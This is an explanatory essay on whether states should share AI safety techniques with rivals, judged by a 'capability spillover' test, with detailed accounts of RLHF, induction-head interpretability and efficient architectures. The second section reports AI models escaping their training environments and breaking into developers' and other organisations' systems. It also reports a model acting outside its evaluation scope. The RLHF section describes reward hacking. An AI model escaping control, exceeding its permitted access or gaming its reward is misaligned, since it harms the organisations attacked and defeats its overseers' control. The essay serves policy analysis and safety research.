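# Capability Spillover as a Test for Sharing AI Safety Research with Rival States

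## Sharing safety research with a rival: the decision and its terms

States and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also develop techniques for making it safer, and they must sometimes decide whether to share those techniques with a rival state. A state that leads in AI has selfish reasons to share them. An AI system that escapes its operators' control in one country can attack computers in another, and a system that helps someone build a weapon endangers people everywhere. But some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable or easier to sell, and sharing those techniques strengthens the rival. Under one proposed rule, the *spillover test*, the developer estimates in advance how much a technique would advance AI capabilities and withholds it if it would advance them much.

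The two states are usually the United States and China, and both had cause for worry in the summer of 2026. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) reports that in July a large group of OpenAI's models escaped their training environment, then broke into the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Anthropic, another American developer, later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was among several that afterwards acted outside the intended scope of their safety evaluations. A technique that kept such a model inside its test environment would be useful to Washington as well as to Moonshot.

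### The terms and the test

AI safety research here means technical work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes it as research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics or similar fields that aims to make AI systems safer. Examples include testing whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, training the model to refuse, and building tools to monitor it while it works.

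An AI system's *capabilities* are the things it can do, such as writing a program, proving a theorem, or breaking into a network. Researchers compare systems using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks measure capabilities, such as solving mathematics problems, while others measure safety, such as how often a model complies with dangerous requests.

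Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing. They then train it further, in a stage called *post-training*, to shape how it behaves, such as whether it follows instructions, what it refuses, and how it handles a question it cannot answer. Much safety work happens at this stage, as does much of the work that makes the model useful enough for people to pay for, which is one reason safety and capability are hard to separate.

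*Capability spillover* is the gain in what AI systems can do, or in how usable and profitable they are, from research done to make them safer. Some researchers call this a capability externality. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. The definition includes usability and profitability because a technique can make a system dependable enough to sell without changing its score on any capability benchmark.

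Under the spillover test, a *sharing state* that holds a safety technique should share it with a *rival state* only if E[S] ≤ t. Here S is the technique's capability spillover, t is the most spillover the sharing state will tolerate, and E[S] is the average of the possible spillovers, each weighted by its probability. For example, a technique with a one-in-ten chance of a large gain, and otherwise no gain, has an expected spillover of a tenth of that large gain. If t is lower than that, the state should not share the technique, even though the most likely outcome is no spillover.

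The formula accounts for the lead a state would lose by sharing a technique, but not for how much safer the rival's systems would become. A technique can therefore pass the test but improve safety too little to be worth sending, or fail it even though sharing would have prevented a disaster that mattered more than the lost lead. A government could fix this by raising t for techniques that promise a large safety benefit, but it would then have to estimate that benefit, which is no easier than estimating the loss.

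### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Rules for research with foreign partners already exist. American universities may ask academics to check sanctions lists for a collaborator's name, and companies report certain investments to screening bodies such as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these tools consider the specific features of a given technology. They name four risks for AI safety research but do not claim the list is complete.

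Cooperation may advance the frontier, meaning the best AI capability anywhere in the world. This can happen because safety and capability improve together in the same system, or because developers use a safety result to make a system fit for deployment. A state that wants the gain for itself alone will object. Someone who thinks the capability is dangerous in any hands will also object, but Bucknall and colleagues observe that this can be a reason not to do the research at all, even without a partner.

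Cooperation may produce a differential advance, meaning that it raises the rival's capability relative to the sharing state's. The rival might apply the results of the project, or benefit from knowledge and resources its researchers gained access to during it.

Sharing some safety research could expose sensitive information about technologies other than AI. Researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI system could do to it, and a joint study would reveal those details to the rival. Testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons raises the same problem.

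A partner with bad intentions could plant a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in a system that both sides work on. It could also divert shared resources, such as computing power, to other uses.

Frontier and differential advance can occur separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose the sharing state's best system scores 100 on some scale of general ability, the rival's scores 80, and a safety technique adds 5 points to any system that lacks it. If the sharing state already uses the technique, handing it over raises the rival to 85 and leaves the frontier at 100, so the only effect is differential, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. If the two states instead develop the technique together and both adopt it, the scores become 105 and 85, which advances the frontier but keeps the gap at 20. A government anxious about its lead would mind the first case far more than the second,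 while a person who fears powerful AI in general might take the opposite view. A spillover estimate therefore has to include whose capability rises, from what level, and for how long. Duration matters because a rival that would have found the technique by itself within six months gains at most six months from receiving it.

American officials have mostly worried about the gap between the United States and China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He has also said he did not think there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were in the lead (Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, a differential advance large enough to close the gap would end the talks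 as well as the US lead.

The spillover test estimates gains in capability, so it covers frontier advance and differential advance but not the other risks. For example, researchers might compile a list of weak points in a national power grid to check whether a model would find them. The list would not help anyone build a better model, so it has no capability spillover and passes the test at any threshold, but no sensible government would send it to a rival. Similarly, a hostile engineer can hide a backdoor in jointly written testing software even if the software is useless for anything except testing. A state that adopts the spillover test therefore still needs an ordinary security review.

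A careless version of the test can miss even differential advance. If the rival's researchers learn more from six months of access to an American laboratory than from the technique they came to study, an estimate of spillover that covers only the technique will be too low.

### What a state can hand over

"Sharing" can mean several different things. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish *coordination*, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them independently, from *collaboration*, in which they work together, and use *cooperation* for both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that examine advanced models.

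Within those categories, what is shared may be an idea, a paper, code, data, or time with skilled people. A monitor, for example, is a second AI model that reads requests to a system and blocks those that look like attempts to make a weapon.

- The general idea fits into the sentence above. A rival that has never thought of it gains a direction to work in, and still has all the work to do.
- A paper adds the design, the training procedure and the results. A competent team could rebuild the monitor from it, with some trial and error.
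- Code removes much of the trial and error, and it contains the small decisions that papers tend to leave out.
- Data, in this case thousands of requests with labels marking them as dangerous or harmless, may be the most expensive part to assemble. It is also the part most likely to contain sensitive material, since realistic examples of weapons requests carry information about weapons.
- Joint work passes on know-how that nobody has written down, and it can give each side some access to the other's systems.

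The spillover test needs to be applied to a particular technique in a particular form, because the same technique might pass as an idea and fail as a joint project. The form also affects the security risks, since a rival can tamper with a shared code base but not with a published paper. Governments have drawn lines of this kind before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to early models being simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets.

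### What already crosses the border

Most AI safety research is already public. Researchers post papers, and often code, that a Chinese laboratory can read as soon as an American one can. The decision to share with a rival is therefore usually a decision to publish, made by a company or university group that may not have had any foreign state in mind, rather than a direct transfer between governments. A government that wanted to use the spillover test would have to apply it to these publication decisions or limit it to the minority of results that laboratories and agencies keep private.

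American and Chinese researchers also write many of the papers together. They collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, Bucknall and colleagues report, and the pattern extends to AI safety. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, and it has remained the largest since. But Americans with no foreign co-authors wrote a significant majority of the safety research. The yearly counts leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, and they count a paper with authors in several foreign countries once for each country. Co-authorship data also cover only published work, which is the part of the field where withholding was never considered.

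Companies have also moved knowledge in both directions. Microsoft set up a lab in China, Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. In 2015, a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field worldwide. It would have been hard to forecast in 1998 which country would gain more from the lab.

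Contact between the governments has been much more limited. The American and Chinese presidents did not discuss AI at a summit until 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva for talks on AI in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The dialogue of 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology. In both, the stated purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". *China, U.S. agree to establish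 AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency, matches this account and gives November as the date of the next round. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Neither of the quoted texts commits anyone to sharing a safety technique, since an exchange of views is coordination at most and an incident channel carries news of failures. Bessent went further on 10 November, about a week before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing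 advanced models before their release". He also expected them to exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command. The Treasury released the prepared text the same day. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises it in the same terms and adds that the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models.

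Testing practices are safety research, so the decision about whether to share it is no longer hypothetical. How hard that decision is depends on what "best practices" turns out to mean. A general procedure for examining a model before release gives a rival little help in building a stronger model. A detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may be no more useful for that purpose, yet still reveal information that neither side wants the other to have. Bessent did not say how officials would decide what to share, but he said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". In September, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

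Scientists have been more confident that much safety research can be shared safely. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make this case in the second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a May 2026 conference. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. They write that companies and nations compete over capabilities, but that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest". They argue that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn serves every party "at little to no competitive cost".

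That is close to a claim that most safety research would pass the spillover test. It carries some weight because the contributors work for competing firms and states, though many of them are also researchers with a professional preference for open exchange. They say only that the interest is "often" mutual and that sharing extends to "much" of what researchers learn, and they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. They cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest, but that paper concludes more cautiously that the risk of cooperating depends on the specific area of research. A method that a company has kept secret because it improves its product clearly falls within the exception. If that method also makes the product safer, a government can't readily tell from the Consensus whether to share it.

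## How a safety technique can raise capabilities

A safety technique can strengthen the state that receives it in several ways, some much easier to foresee than others. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, divides the safety work that carries this risk into three kinds.

- Directly dual-use work serves opposite ends without any change. RAND's example is RLHF, which can train a system to uphold freedom and equality or to uphold Chinese Communist Party ideology.
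- Repurposable work needs some adaptation. A developer can turn a test of hacking ability into training material for hacking.
- Insight-producing work yields knowledge about how models function, which engineers may later use to design better ones.

RLHF raises capabilities because people tend to give higher ratings to more capable answers, and because the training makes a model pleasant enough to sell. The RLHF example concerns whose values a model adopts, which is separate from capability spillover, since learning to recite party doctrine does not make a model better at mathematics.

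RAND classifies techniques by their content. To apply the spillover test, a government also has to know how a technique raises capabilities, because that determines whether anyone can predict the gain. There are six main ways this can happen, and more than one can apply to the same technique.

### Direct gains in performance

In the simplest case, a researcher changes a model to raise its score on a safety measure, and the change also makes the model better at ordinary tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by expressing confidence that matches how often it is right, or by asserting only what it believes. Getting more facts right is a gain in capability, so the paper advises researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibrated confidence and honesty instead.

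Training a model on people's ratings causes a similar problem. Users prefer smarter models, so developers are partly training the model to be smarter. Process supervision, which rewards a model for each sound step in its reasoning, is a harder case to judge.

Direct gains are the easiest to detect before sharing a technique, because a developer can run a model on capability benchmarks with and without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure a technique's effects on both safety and capabilities. A technique can sometimes improve safety with little effect on capabilities. In anomaly detection, for example, a model has to notice inputs unlike those in its training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without much effect on accuracy.

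### Products fit to sell

A safety technique can raise capabilities indirectly by making a model easier to sell. RLHF is the best-known technique to have had this effect. Suppose a bank refuses to let customers use a model because one answer in a hundred is abusive or invents a fee. A safety technique cuts that to one in a hundred thousand, and the bank signs a contract. The model's mathematics score is unchanged, but the developer now has revenue to spend on chips and staff, and investors who see the contract will fund a larger model.

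The gain in capability comes from the extra money a technique brings the developer, perhaps a year or more later, and in models that may no longer use the technique. Capability benchmarks run before release would miss it. A forecaster would have to predict how customers and investors will behave, which safety researchers are not trained to do. As a rough warning sign, the commercial effect could be large if the fault that a technique repairs is the main thing keeping customers away.

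### Evaluations that double as training material

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a safety team writes 500 hacking puzzles, each with a hidden password that proves the model has broken in, and a program that checks the password. A developer could use the same puzzles and program for training. The model would attempt each puzzle many times, and the training would strengthen the behavior that led to success.

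A rival can benefit without training on the puzzles. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical test of a dangerous capability lets anyone trying to build that capability measure their progress. A difficult public test can also become a target as developers compete for the top score. Bucknall and colleagues call this benchmark-chasing and note that it could do some good if the test mainly measures safety.

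Evaluators also need to know the most that a model can do, since a test that underrates a model can make it look safer than it is. They use *elicitation techniques* to draw out its best performance, such as telling it to "think step by step". The model then writes out intermediate steps before answering and can use each one to work out the next. Bucknall and colleagues report that this instruction significantly improved performance on many tasks, and that developers now build it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. The phrase came from general research on reasoning, so it is not an example of safety work leaking into capabilities. But it shows why evaluators' methods are sensitive, because an instruction that brings out a model's full ability in a test also does so in ordinary use.

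This kind of spillover is fairly easy to see. A set of tasks with an automatic scorer already provides most of what a training set needs, and an evaluator who tries an elicitation technique measures the improvement while using it. It is harder to know whether the rival already has something as good.

### Insights that inspire new designs

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. RAND notes that interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems, making the systems more efficient but no safer. The clearest case began with a paper from Anthropic.

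Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most use a design called the Transformer, in which components called *attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If a letter mentions "Mrs Okafor" and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. In symbols, the rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B].

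This takes two attention heads. The first attaches a record of the previous token to each token, so "Okafor" carries the record "Mrs". When the model reaches "Mrs" for the second time, the second head attends to the token whose record is "Mrs", which is "Okafor", and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training.

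Olsson and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering models would help researchers deal with present safety problems and anticipate future ones. Their paper offered no method for building a better model. They proposed that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, meaning a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They examined 34 Transformers during training and disabled heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, disabling induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and they called their overall case "preliminary and indirect".

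Less than ten months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the idea to design a new architecture. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. *State space models* avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning.

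In the induction head task, a special marker appears in a string of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall task, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" and has to answer "2". Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across a sequence, and built a new layer, H3, to supply both:

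Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three signals computed from the input, and ⊙ multiplies two signals position by position. SSM_shift is a short memory that shifts by one place at each step, so it can show which token came just before, and SSM_diag is a long memory. When the model reads "2" just after "a", the inner multiplication stores "2" in the long memory, and the outer multiplication retrieves it when "a" returns. The short memory does much the same job as the first head in Olsson and colleagues' pair.

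The table below compares results on the artificial tasks with results on real text. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A hybrid keeps two attention layers and uses the state space design for its other layers.

| Design | Induction head task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity, pure model | Perplexity, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
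| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (attention) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

### How much the induction-head research contributed

Among the pure models, H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer. The hybrid results are weaker evidence that interpretability produced the gain. The older Gated State Spaces design did little better than guessing on the induction head task, yet its hybrid beat the Transformer by 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the H3 hybrid. Most of the advantage therefore came from combining attention and state space layers, probably because two attention layers can handle the recall that Gated State Spaces could not.

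Fu and colleagues also had other sources. They took the multiplications from linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less computation. Much of the speed in training came from FlashConv, an algorithm they developed that works for any state space model. Associative recall was also an existing test. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, lists papers from 2014 to 2017 that used it. The induction-head research added a reason to think that success on such a small puzzle mattered for real language, and a second puzzle on which one of the older designs failed almost completely.

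Two later papers built on H3. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised it and used test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. Its model, with 335 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), matched a Transformer's performance with 20% less computation. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) simplified the H3 design and drew on the induction head task and one other for the idea that a model should choose what to remember according to what it reads. Its model of about three billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as Transformers of similar size. These gains are substantial, but all three papers tested small language models, and their results do not show how much the designs would help in the largest systems.

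A Chinese company provides the more direct example. As a Transformer writes, it stores information about every earlier token for its attention heads to use. With long documents this store, the *key-value cache*, can take up more memory than the model itself. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), all at Huawei, write in *RazorAttention* that earlier work on induction heads motivated their method for shrinking the cache. To find which heads behave like induction heads, they feed a model a run of random tokens repeated four times. Olsson and colleagues had defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, so the Huawei team was in effect using a scientific definition as an engineering tool.

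Huawei's method keeps the full cache for the 14% of heads that show the strongest induction behaviour, and for another 1% that look back to earlier copies of the current token. The remaining heads keep little more than recent tokens and an averaged summary of the rest. This cuts the cache by more than 70%. For the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, a Chinese model, the average score on a set of long-document tasks fell only from 46.15 to 45.97. In a separate check on one task, protecting randomly chosen heads worked no better than protecting none, so the method depended on knowing which heads mattered.

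Researchers have continued this line of research. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes work from the same year by Zisman and colleagues, who built induction heads into systems that learn by trial and error so that training would be more stable and need less data. It also notes that researchers seldom use such insights to design training data and then test the result using the same amount of computation, so firm measurements of the benefit are scarce. *BOSCH* (2026), which is about choosing attention heads that can work with only nearby text, includes an adapted version of Huawei's method.

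Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who supports interpretability, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the discovery of induction heads contributed to better state space models, including H3. He also cites improved vision models, and thinks it unfair of sceptics to claim, as they commonly do, that interpretability has played no prominent part in AI's major advances. But he writes that he still has no success story to point to on safety. If he is right, the induction-head work had contributed to several more efficient designs before interpretability had much to show for safety. A government that applied the spillover test to that work would have been weighing early and fairly concrete capability gains against a safety benefit that was still only hoped for.

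Inspired designs are the hardest form of spillover to predict. A reviewer reading Olsson and colleagues' paper in March 2022 could have guessed that understanding attention would help someone replace it. The reviewer would have needed unusual luck to guess who would do so, or that a telecommunications company would use the same finding to save memory two years later. Withholding the code would not have done much to prevent this spillover, because later teams could work from the idea.

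### Safer systems in riskier uses

Drivers with seatbelts and good brakes may drive faster. RAND applies this analogy to AI, arguing that an organisation that can control its systems better will trust them with more dangerous work, including military work. American officials had a similar worry about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Making a model usable where its owner would not previously have risked it counts as capability spillover under the broad definition, even if the model itself does not improve.

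Total risk depends on how much people use AI systems as well as on how safe each use is. Suppose a military runs 100 AI systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. It should expect two accidents a year. If a new control technique halves the chance to 1% and the military responds by running 300 systems, it should expect three, even though the technique worked as intended. If it ran only 150 systems, it should expect 1.5, fewer than the original two.

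RAND sees three dangers for the United States in this: a stronger competitor, unreliable systems in military roles where they might start a crisis, and accidents that spread beyond China's borders. It recommends favouring non-technical subjects such as incident reporting, but concedes that some of these could also encourage riskier use. Withholding technical papers would therefore not remove the problem.

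Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a related objection, that safety work creates a false impression of safety and leads companies to release models sooner. They see this mainly as a problem to guard against later, since many companies had no credible safety effort in 2022. False confidence is worse than the seatbelt case because users take the extra risk without any protection.

The direction of the effect is easy to predict, but its size depends on decisions by commanders and executives in the rival state, so tests on the model can't measure it. The effect is likely to be largest for the techniques that work best, which is a problem for a rule meant to let good safety research through.

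### Shared tools and computing

Safety researchers need software for running experiments and a lot of computing power, and neither is specific to safety. A program that runs many safety tests on a model can run capability tests just as well, and a computing cluster built for studying dangerous behaviour can also train a more powerful model.

Bucknall and colleagues accept that general software could speed up capability research, but suspect that it may add little because so much infrastructure already exists. The risk that a partner will divert shared computing power is obvious from the start, and the partners can monitor for it, at least on a cluster they run together. Software is harder to monitor because it can be copied and used out of sight.

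### Who gains from each route

When a state shares a technique it already uses, its rival's capabilities improve relative to its own. This applies both to techniques that directly improve performance and to private techniques for eliciting a model's existing capabilities. If both states adopt a new method at the same time, most of the commercial benefit may go to the leading state, because its companies have stronger models to sell.

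Public benchmarks and shared testing software help everyone who builds models. Bucknall and colleagues add that partners on a shared system can more easily notice a rival's progress, which makes the rival less likely to gain a large advantage undetected. Better control helps the rival if poor control had kept its systems out of military use. The sharing state then faces a stronger opponent as well as accidents involving those systems.

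A more efficient design helps a rival catch up when it brings something important within the rival's reach. Suppose one country has 100,000 chips and the other 10,000, and a new design halves the number needed for any task. Both can now do twice as much, and the ratio is still ten to one. But if a nationwide AI service used to need 15,000 chips and now needs 7,500, the country with fewer chips can run it for the first time, while the other already could. More efficient designs are often said to favour the rival, and RAND argues that they help developers with fewer resources, such as Chinese companies under American export controls on advanced chips. Whether a particular design helps the rival catch up depends on how close the rival already was, so a reviewer would need to know that.

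## How RLHF works and how it turned language models into products

RLHF was developed to address a weakness in *reinforcement learning*, a way of training in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the reward. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as one and a loss as zero. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a clear summary or a tactful reply, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better, and RLHF turns those judgements into a reward.

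### The method step by step

Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text, and then do three things.

1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many requests, and people mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It reads a request and an answer and produces a single number, the answer's score.
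3. The first model answers more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that its scores rise. The developer subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from where it stood at the end of step 1.

The third step needs no people. The reward model stands in for them, and it can score far more answers than anyone could read.

Reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In RLHF the gap between two answers' scores gives the chance that a person prefers one of them:

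P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to request x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half, and a large positive gap gives nearly one. The developer trains the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, where y₁ is always the answer that the person chose, E is the average over all comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm:

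loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant how to close an account. Answer A lists the steps, and answer B begins with the history of the bank. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. If a person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If they choose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training changes the two scores more than if they had chosen A.

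In step 3 the model earns this reward for an answer y:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y when given x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model after step 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the model from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model may give high scores to nonsense when the text is unfamiliar.

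Suppose β is 0.02 and the trained model is now 100 times as likely as the starting model to write answer A. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the penalty is 0.09 and A's reward is 1.2 − 0.09 = 1.11. Now suppose the model also produces a strange answer of 100 tokens, full of flattery, that the reward model scores at 2.0. If the trained model is twice as likely as the starting model to write each token, it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely to write the whole answer. The logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is 69, so the penalty is 1.39 and the flattering answer's reward is only 0.61, which is lower than A's despite its higher score.

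### Robots, games and summaries, 2017 to 2020

People had trained machines on human ratings before, but mostly on small problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, scaled the idea up to modern neural networks. Their motive was partly safety. If a designer writes a reward that only roughly describes a task, such as scrambling an egg, a robot may collect the reward without doing what the designer wanted. They connected this problem to wider concerns that AI systems would pursue objectives that conflict with human values.

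In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually picked the better one within five seconds. With 700 such choices per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were uneven on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 choices each. Training on human feedback beat the ordinary method on the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, but the agent failed to get past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also used 900 choices, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they did not know how to write a reward by hand.

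Feedback was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in labour and $25 in computing. They wanted to make human oversight affordable enough to use on the most advanced systems, and they succeeded. But an affordable way to teach a machine a task that nobody can specify is useful to any AI developer, whether or not they care about safety.

Paul Christiano, the first author, went on to co-write each of the OpenAI papers that brought the method to language. The first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The researchers considered learning rewards from language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks", a phrase that covers both the commercial and the protective purpose. They used 5,000 comparisons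 to train the model to continue a passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. People preferred the descriptive results to those of the model without this training 86% of the time.

Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but some raters seem to have looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy, so the models may have learned to satisfy that shortcut. Reinforcement learning tends to exploit gaps between the reward and the real aim, a fault called *reward hacking*.

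Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries a year later with larger models, closer supervision of the raters, and 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback over human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained part but not most of their advantage. Stiennon and colleagues again cited long-term concerns about misaligned AI. They also published the comparisons, and the 2019 team had published code, so a foreign laboratory could have started from either.

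### InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and a great deal of knowledge, but it was awkward to use. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. This was a reasonable continuation, because one writing exercise often follows another on the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what its user asked.

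The team hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that included spotting harmful text. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 requests and ranked answers for 33,000. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 requests without human labels. Most of the requests came from customers who had tried earlier versions on OpenAI's website. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which was efficient because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

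Contractors then compared the models on requests from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when researchers gave GPT-3 worked examples to steer it. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

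People preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3 because it did what they had asked, even though it was less capable. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the sensible ending to a short passage, the small InstructGPT got 55.9% right when shown examples and the large GPT-3 got 79.1%.

As a safety technique, RLHF had mixed results. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues regarded this obedience as perhaps its greatest limitation. It resulted from their instructions to contractors, which put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only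 in the final evaluation.

The procedure also took little computing. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day), while GPT-3's original training had taken 3,640. With under 2% of that computing, OpenAI got a model far better suited to its customers' requests, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that such work was, for the time being, a better investment than training larger models.

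### The alignment tax

RLHF made the model worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an *alignment tax*, meaning the performance a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. They reduced it by also training the model, during reinforcement learning, to predict samples of its original training text. This added γE[log π(z)] to the objective, where z is a passage of that text and γ is the weight given to predicting it.

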